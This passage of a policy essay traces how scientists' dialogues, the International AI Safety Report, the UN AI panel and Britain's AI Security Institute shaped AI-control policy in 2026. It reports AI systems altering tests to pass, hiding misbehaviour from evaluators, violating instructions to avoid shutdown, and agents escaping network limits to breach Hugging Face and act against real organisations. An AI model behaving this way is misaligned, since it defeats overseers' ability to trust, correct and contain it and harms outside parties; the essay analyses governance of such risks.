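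The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the Venice recommendations. Both require a developer to define levels of risk in advance, examine loss of control and justify a release. Bengio signed the Venice statement and helped to draft the Code. But the Venice signatories said they were building on companies' existing safety policies, so the similarities may come from those policies.

Chinese officials were already talking about control of AI before the dialogues began, so they did not need to learn the vocabulary there. In July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this remark with other official statements. On 20 October 2023, eleven days before the scientists published their Oxford statement,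 the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议*, or Global AI Governance Initiative, called for safe, reliable, controllable and fair AI. The same four qualities appear in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024).

The idea of red lines has had a clearer influence, though mainly on voluntary texts. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for developers that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. But the laboratory's director had already proposed warning lines and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing dialogue and two months before Venice, so the scientists in Venice may have borrowed at least the idea of warning lines from him.

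That same month, two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank, signed the Shanghai statement. Days later, the academy led the release of a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies can sign; twenty-two had done so. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), as published by the website Secrss, adds clauses on international cooperation and frontier risks, though Concordia AI points out that it does not define those risks. The framework contains no equivalent of the Beijing red lines.

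There is better evidence that scientific exchange affected what Chinese officials took seriously. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the origins of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, to a small group of concerned scientists in the late 2010s. It concludes that AI safety became a legitimate policy subject in China partly because senior Chinese figures attended Britain's 2023 summit and signed an international statement about extinction risk. The summit and the statement were not part of the three series, but they involved the same kind of exchange. Domestic advice also mattered. Zheng Nanning, who had signed none of the dialogues' statements, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned that July that self-improving AI could escape human control.

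On 17 July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, said in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* that AI must always remain under human control and called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026). In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this is his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggests that, as Chinese models catch up, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share the concerns of people such as the Global Call's signatories. This motive is plausible, but it does not show that Xi or his speechwriters had read the call.

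It is also uncertain whether he meant the same thing by "control" as Russell does. Arcesati notes that the word in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment. Chinese standards give some support for her caution. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards for filtering training data and testing models with hostile questions, partly to keep their answers within the Communist Party's limits on information. A model that passed those tests would be under control in one official sense, even if nobody knew whether it would resist being shut down.

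## Scientific assessments commissioned by governments

Officials have less excuse to ignore an assessment that governments requested than a joint statement by scientists they never consulted. Two bodies now assess the evidence on AI for dozens of countries. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

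### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe five groups:

- The writing team has more than 30 members and is led by Bengio. It has full discretion over the text.
- The Expert Advisory Panel comments on a complete draft. Its members are nominees of 29 named countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN.
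- Twenty-four senior advisers, all prominent researchers, comment on the same draft.
- Companies and civil society organisations also review it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part.
- The secretariat consists of nine staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

Governments therefore choose some of the reviewers but cannot veto any of the text. The advisory panel gave "technical feedback only", and neither the panel nor the Safety Report endorses any policy. Britain has the closest connection to the report, since its officials help to run the secretariat, the Crown owns the copyright and a British minister wrote one of the forewords. The nominating countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

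The senior advisers include Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who argues that AI is a normal technology and not a potential superintelligence. Russell can suggest corrections to the evidence that governments read, but the writers decide which comments to accept. Because the published text does not attribute changes to individual advisers, nobody outside the project can tell whether he changed anything.

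### What it found about control and objectives

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise in the most capable general-purpose systems. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. They divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. They count loss of control as a malfunction, which means it could happen even if nobody was trying to misuse the system.

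Their most important finding about control was that models had become more likely to distinguish safety tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. For instance, a model asked to repair a program might alter the check that decides whether the program works, getting a high score without doing what the tester wanted. The vacuum robot in Russell's textbook exploited a similar loophole in its reward.

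This is evidence that systems do not always pursue the objectives people intend. It does not show that a model has a lasting goal of its own, because a model can exploit a badly designed test without having any goal beyond that test. But it weakens the evidence from pre-release tests, on which both Amodei's proposals to the Senate and the EU's Code of Practice rely heavily.

Policymakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society unprepared for serious harm. Russell proposes putting the burden of proof on developers, so that they bear the consequences of the uncertainty. The Safety Report does not recommend this or any other solution. It records that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, that most such efforts remained voluntary, and that a few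 jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

### The UN's panel of forty

The General Assembly created the UN panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution A/RES/79/325. An open call attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, TradeArabia reported. Secretary-General António Guterres drew up a shortlist, and the Assembly appointed 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. Guterres said the panel would let all states engage on an equal footing "regardless of their technological capacity", according to Euronews.

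Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The other members include people from universities, companies, civil society and governments in all five UN regions, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. Two of them, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, are also senior advisers to the Safety Report.

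The panel must publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can issue shorter briefs on urgent topics. According to the United Nations, the panel updates the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons, on which Russell advised the House of Lords.

States disagreed over how much influence governments should have over the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed. The panel's members decide what to publish, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

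The UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke says member states had not wanted to give it that job. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report four months after its first meeting. By then its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report covers far more subjects than the Safety Report, including farming, schools, jobs, children's rights and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly.

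The panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking. In laboratory tests, some systems had violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. This resembles Russell's argument that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. However, laboratory scenarios may encourage behaviour that would be rare elsewhere. The panel also said there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, would follow their instructions.

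Its findings on human oversight apply directly to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The panel said that nobody had yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement that makes clear when people should intervene and whether they can reverse what a system has done. Adding a human reviewer to every step does not necessarily improve the results. People are most useful where a case is very uncertain, depends on context, needs an ethical judgement or cannot yet be checked automatically. A company that followed this advice might have a person review a few difficult decisions thoroughly instead of quickly approving thousands.

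The panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and infer from inputs how to generate outputs. The OECD had earlier deleted only the words "human-defined" from its own definition, but the panel left objectives out of its general definition altogether. It mentions goals only in its definition of an AI agent, which acts "towards achieving goals". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that successive definitions have obscured the role of designers and developers, but acknowledges that the panel also wrote that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. Leaving people out of the definition does not excuse them, but officials may copy the definition without the rest of the report.

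The ban on prescribing policy proved hard to obey. The panel wrote that agentic AI "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that a UN platform was a promising place for governments and developers to talk. It also said that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" countries pool resources. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* presents the fund as the panel's own proposed response. That overstates the panel's cautious wording, but readers could reasonably conclude that the panel supports a policy of its host organisation.

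### The brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief covers an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have been separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No person directed the individual steps, according to the brief. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research.

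According to Bengio, researchers had long warned that people could lose control of a system if its goal was misaligned, it was capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. All three conditions were present in this incident. A company can address each one differently, by changing how it trains a model, limiting what the model can do, or isolating it better from other computers. Better isolation is the quickest remedy, but it leaves the model's goal unchanged and may fail against a more capable model.

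The panel concluded that agents trained by current methods may acquire their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It explained how training can produce two kinds of misbehaviour. In reward hacking, a system earns its reward without doing the intended task, as the robot does when it recycles dirt. In reward tampering, the system interferes with the mechanism that gives the reward, as the robot would if it rewired its own dirt sensor.

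In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It considered its findings about training more worrying. It left open whether current safeguards would still work against agents that can understand and evade them. The panel also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure at one company can spread across borders and no country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

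The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that people would remain in control. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for decision-makers, without recommending a policy.

The finding about training supports Russell's criticism of the standard model, but the panel's published summary does not endorse his alternative. A machine that was uncertain what people wanted might have asked before entering another company's systems. Other improvements in training or a properly secured network might also have prevented the breach.

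### A misaligned model or a negligent company

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief presents a company's failure as a technical mystery. In their view, a harmful shortcut was the logical result of a fixed goal, no legitimate way to achieve it and only weak rules against the alternatives, so the system itself did not fail. They also ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief rather than a more ordinary security failure.

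Tucker and colleagues' account of the mechanism is close to Russell's account of a machine with a badly chosen objective. They disagree with the panel about responsibility. They want governments to rely on corporate liability, which requires no agreement about human extinction. The brief also discusses liability, but it raises difficult questions about what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and who pays when the losses are too large for one company.

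The two explanations are compatible. A factory owner can be liable for an explosion that chemists still need to explain. Courts could hold an AI company responsible without settling whether its model had a goal, and the threat of damages might make other companies more careful. But courts normally award damages after the harm has occurred, and the threat of damages cannot deter a company from causing a loss many times larger than it could pay. Preventing such a loss requires some understanding of how training produces the behaviour that causes it.

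Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the brief's language is stronger. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, but elsewhere it says that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of their group. The critics warn that a model's written reasoning shows only which words are plausible given its training and the situation, not what it intends. The breach of Hugging Face's systems is a fact whatever the agents wrote about it, but claims about why they did it are less secure because they depend more on interpreting that text.

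### Why the climate panel lets governments approve its summaries

United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC gives governments much more power over what its scientists publish than the AI panel does.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel | IPCC |
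|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Summit of governments, 2023 | General Assembly, 2025 | UN agencies, 1988 |
| What governments choose | Members of the advisory panel | All 40 members, from a shortlist | The leadership |
| Who controls the text | The writing team | The members | Scientists, but governments approve the summary for policymakers |
| Usual interval | About a year | A year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years |
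| Policy recommendations | None | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Government representatives approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has accepted a sentence about rising temperatures cannot easily call it propaganda later, but the process also gives governments a chance to weaken the wording. Oweke says the approval process has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

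Such a process would be too slow for AI, because an assessment would be obsolete before governments had agreed on its summary. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend continued for the six years of a short IPCC cycle, the length would grow more than a thousandfold.

The UN panel is faster because governments have given up control, but their lack of control also makes it easier for them to disown the results. According to the panel's disclaimer, its findings do not represent the views of the UN or any government. Working quickly may also reduce quality. Oweke points out that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

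The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that experts draft the annual report and that a separate advisory council review it and add footnotes. This compromise between scientific independence and political legitimacy would have let governments object to a finding without deleting it, and readers would have seen who disagreed.

The scientists' disagreements are also hard to see. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and members do not have to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that this approach obscures disputes that the panel's mandate requires it to document. They want the panel to publish competing views and state how confident it is in each conclusion. The September brief partly did this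 by noting that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely.

### Who pays the assessors

The UN panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had not published the amounts or conditions of the donations, or declarations of its members' interests. They said readers needed more than a list of names, but that the omissions were not evidence that donors had captured the panel.

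Other scientific bodies differ in how openly they handle experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and in reports. IPCC scientists make confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews. Tucker and colleagues preferred the most open of these approaches for the AI panel, along with a conflict-of-interest committee that could require members to withdraw from a discussion. They also suggested pooling donations so that no government's money paid for a particular report.

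On 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face, Byline Times published an investigation by Nafeez Ahmed, who reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) states in its headline that the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. This is a serious concession for a body that presents independence as its main strength, although it does not show that a donor changed a finding.

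The effect of such ties is also hard to predict. A donor with a stake in OpenAI might want a milder account of the incident, while one who fears human extinction might want the panel to stress loss of control. The same donor can have both motives. Publishing a member's funding would let readers consider these possibilities but not determine which one applied.

The panel's members have the formal status of UN "experts on mission" and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The panel's existing rules don't address financial dependence. Someone whose institute depends on a donor may hesitate to offend that donor even without receiving instructions. States left the panel's leaders to write its rules of procedure, and the IPCC's equivalent rules include a policy on conflicts of interest.

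Employment creates a more obvious conflict. Oweke counted four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the panel of people who know how companies train and test their models. The Oxford proposal would instead have capped the number of members with these ties. Bengio has a different kind of interest. He is co-president of LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI as an alternative to systems that act. A finding that current training methods are dangerous strengthens the case for his project, so he has an interest in that finding even if it is correct.

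The critics also have connections, which they disclosed. Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published both of her group's articles, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Few organisations working on AI policy lack such connections, which is a reason to require the same disclosure from everyone.

Similar complaints arose in 2023 about advisers who worked more closely with lawmakers. In October that year, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, CHAI's largest known donor, was funding AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that this would lead policymakers to focus on distant catastrophes and favour licensing rules that suited the leading companies. People in congressional offices can help write bills, so a donor's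 influence there could be more direct than on a panel that may not recommend policy.

In Britain, The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) criticised the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano, one of the taskforce's advisers, had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021, and the taskforce was about to receive early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The campaigners saw a conflict between his past employment and his new role. The government had reason to want him because few people outside the companies had comparable experience.

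### The same people as advocates

Bengio does not recommend policies in the Safety Report, but he does elsewhere. In 2023 he urged US senators to restrict or ban the development of some very advanced systems. He and Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the report, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In April 2026 Bengio signed the London statement, which called for binding rules on the release of dangerous models.

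The contrast is sharper for Russell. In February 2026, the month the Safety Report appeared, he gave members of the European Parliament figures for the chance of human extinction, which he attributed to most experts. Seven months later, the UN panel concluded that "no reliable estimate" of the likelihood of such outcomes was available. The two statements could both be true, because Russell was reporting what he believed experts think, while the panel was judging whether anyone has good grounds for a number. But legislators would get very different impressions depending on which statement they heard.

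In Pielke's terms, Bengio moves between the roles of honest broker and issue advocate. His advocacy is public, so it is not the stealth advocacy that Pielke objects to. Readers can compare his opinions with the evidence in the Safety Report. An official may still mistake Bengio's personal opinion for a finding of the body he chairs, or suspect that a finding is only his opinion. Other members can reduce this risk by challenging the text, but the public cannot see how often they do.

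The launch of the UN's preliminary report showed how quickly scientific and political roles can blur. Bengio described the evidence in a United Nations press release, saying that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. At the same launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Guterres is a politician and free to say so, but many people will have heard the scientific finding and the political demand as one message.

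### Whether governments have acted

Governments discussed the Safety Report at India's AI summit in February 2026. Alondra Nelson, one of the report's senior advisers, said there that it was meant to provide a "ground truth" without prescribing policy. She also called for stronger political will to act on the findings, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. The UN panel presented its preliminary report to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, Mila reported. Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September, two days after the panel published its brief.

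The clearest effect so far is on other scientific work. The UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including on the evidence dilemma, and the Singapore Consensus used the report as a source for its research priorities. As of early December, no government appears to have publicly attributed a law or regulation to either body.

Most of the known political reactions to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident came before the panel's brief, so the brief cannot have caused them. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. By early September, members of Congress had sent questions, Senator Bernie Sanders had written a bill to ban superintelligence and companies had made a joint pledge, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The brief may still have helped diplomats from countries without AI laboratories to understand the incident.

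In June 2026, before the panel had published anything, the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide. This was the strongest government intervention of the summer, and the department reversed it after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues cite it as an example of the discretionary action that the panel might encourage by describing existing laws as inadequate. It also shows that a government can act against a developer within days without an international assessment.

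Assessments can take years to have an effect. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments used it to negotiate the UN climate convention they adopted in 1992. The UN's AI panel first met in March 2026, and its preliminary report had been out for only five months at the start of December.

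## Britain in 2026: the AI Security Institute's letter and the proposed Manchester Compact

The members of the UN's panel are independent of the governments they inform, but Britain also employs its own scientific advisers at the AI Security Institute (AISI). On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He quoted their letter in Parliament the next day and called for an international agreement on AI safety, the Manchester Compact.

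### From a taskforce to an institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised it early access to their models that June. In November Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons rather than on bias.

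The government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe", and that some experts feared humanity could lose control of advanced systems. The main worry in the 2026 letter therefore dates back to the institute's founding in 2023, but there was little evidence then that AI could speed up its own development.

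AISI tries to find dangerous abilities before a model reaches the public. According to its *Incident Report* (August 2026), its testers give models access to the open internet and disable some safety filters. Few outsiders get such access to models, and AISI has it only because companies agree. Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, describes the British approach as largely voluntary. She asked Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, what the authorities could do if a company ignored warnings and released a dangerous model. "We don't think the UK has safeguards to stop that peril," he said.

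AISI has also seen agents misbehave first-hand, when it lost control of one of its own tests. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action on the internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

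### The evidence in the letter

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Their most precise evidence concerns cyberattacks. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February, the doubling time had fallen to under five months with newer models, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

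Researchers usually measure the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. Doubling every eight months means growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and doubling every five months means a factor of about 5.3. AISI describes its set of cyber tasks as "narrow", so the trend may not hold for other kinds of work.

The letter's other main subject was the use of AI to build AI. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, explains how this works. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Better AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces better AI. If the process needed no people, it would be recursive self-improvement.

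GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains why this loop might run very fast. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but a company could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of an automated researcher in parallel. The loop could slow down because each discovery may take more work than the last and some tasks may be hard to automate. AISI also expects that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

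The available figures come mostly from the companies. Anthropic estimates that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that de Zoete and Burnikell also cited OpenAI, which valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. That figure measures how much OpenAI uses the agents, and the value of their discoveries could be much higher or lower.

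On safety, the directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently behave as its developers intend. They said that present techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This lack of evidence does not prove that the techniques will fail. Burnham did not propose the rule that Russell recommended to the US Senate, which would require developers to prove a system safe and would therefore keep it off the market if that evidence were missing.

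De Zoete and Burnikell were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that they also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is a severe form of the evidence dilemma that the International AI Safety Report describes.

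### How Burnham presented the advice

On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. He read out two passages of the letter, both containing the words "highly uncertain". Between them he added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the official transcript, shows that this was his own comment. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed it to AISI, which made the scientists seem more confident than they were.

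He also linked the letter to a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline days earlier. He said the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, though the investigation had only begun. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may reflect victims getting better at recognising AI. More importantly, these attacks are evidence of misuse rather than of humans losing control of AI.

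### The four guardrails

Burnham's central principle was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
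- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. Burnham told the committee that these experts might work inside the companies' laboratories.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that developers keep it away from people who would do harm with it.

The second guardrail has no deadline for reporting an incident. By comparison, a bill before Parliament would give essential services 24 hours to report a serious cyberattack, and AISI took a week to disclose its own incident in July.

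Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at a summit in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham hopes to conclude the Manchester Compact at a leaders' summit in November 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit, so it will be helping to write rules as well as assessing evidence.

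### What "AI does what we want" would require

The first guardrail is the closest any head of government in these cases has come to addressing Russell's question of what a machine should aim at. It differs from his three principles in several ways.

| | Human-compatible principles | Burnham's guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Whose wants count | Everyone's preferences | "We", which he has not defined |
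| How the machine knows them | It starts out uncertain and learns from behaviour | Not covered |
| What counts as control | The machine defers because it may be wrong | People notice a fault and step in |
| Who checks | Designers apply the principles; Russell separately wants developers to prove safety to regulators | Independent experts, not yet chosen |

"We" cannot mean whoever is using the system, because an AI that criminals used to attack the Department for Work and Pensions would be doing what its users wanted. It might mean the developers, whose intentions were the standard in AISI's letter, but a recommender system that keeps people clicking also does what the social media company wants. Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, which suggests a third answer. That would be difficult to write into a G20 text, because China and Saudi Arabia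 are members. Russell's principles include everybody, which avoids choosing a group but leaves open how a machine should settle conflicts between people.

"Want" is also ambiguous, because people can ask for something and regret getting it, as King Midas did. Unlike Russell's principles, Burnham's guardrail would allow a machine that is certain of a fixed objective, as long as the objective turned out to be acceptable and people could interrupt the machine.

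The clause about noticing when AI goes wrong adds to Russell's principles, which concern the machine's design, not the equipment or skill of the people watching it. It is also the hardest part to satisfy, since de Zoete and Burnikell doubt that oversight will keep up. Suppose an AI system runs a thousand experiments overnight and uses the results to change how a company trains its next model. An engineer who inspects the finished model can refuse to release it but may not be able to tell which change made it deceptive.

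Whether she has retained control depends on where people must be able to step in. Burnham told the committee that there had to be control "at every level", which suggests that a veto over the finished product would not be enough. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 set a more exact red line, which would forbid a system to improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Neither rule requires the machine to be willing to accept correction, and nor does Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

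AISI's experience makes it an obvious candidate to do the checking. However, it would be evaluating companies against standards it had helped to write, while relying on the same companies for access to their models. A developer could give the experts access, be told that its precautions were poor and still release the model, because the guardrail gives nobody the power to stop the release.

### Who else advised him

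Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on AISI's letter. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days. His office says he pressed Amodei and Hassabis on what their own research showed, how worried they were and what governments should do. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a fuller record of the exchange, Burnham said his intervention came from these conversations, from AISI and from talks with other leaders. He said even people at the companies were becoming worried about the acceleration.

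Parliament had been gathering advice since September. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Later that month Byrne called AISI to give evidence on 13 October and also invited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. Coxon said there was a strong chance that everyone could die in the immediate future, which others in the industry disputed.

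The minister, Narayan, replied to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Byrne's committee published a report on AI safety in mid-November, and Byrne told Burnham that the four guardrails echoed many of the report's principles.

The wording of AISI's central warning was not new either. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an earlier statement in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies warned of a real risk that automated research would accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

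The letter probably did not cause the policy. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and his office is unlikely to have devised four guardrails and a cabinet committee in the day after the letter arrived. AISI had briefed him beforehand, so it may well have shaped the plan in private. The letter gave him a public, scientific reason for announcing the plan. Russell's meetings at Downing Street and the Foreign Office took place in 2023, under Sunak, and no public document connects them to the guardrails.

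### Reactions from Parliament and industry

Byrne welcomed the guardrails but asked whether companies would accept them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good reasons to withhold such evidence, since publishing everything about how AI speeds up research might help more companies speed up theirs. The second guardrail could therefore conflict with the first. An inspector who sees the evidence in confidence would avoid this problem, though the public would then have to trust the inspector.

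Amodei published an essay that week on the need to pace development of the most advanced AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the essay set out five things AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. A company that acts alone achieves little if its competitors do not follow, which is a practical argument for an agreement between states.

In Denmark, Fischer-Nielsen (2026) noted in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* that the letter had alarmed Britain's leader, whose country had taken a looser approach to AI policy than the rest of Europe. Britain has a mixed record on international agreements. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, partly because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

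### American opposition to global governance

The United States has the most power to weaken the compact, because most of the leading developers are American. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. President Trump wrote a year later that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The US government spends about $10 million a year on its counterpart to AISI, an eighth of AISI's budget.

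Burnham nevertheless borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump. He told the committee that he wanted a conversation about "global guardrails" so that everyone would be speaking the same language.

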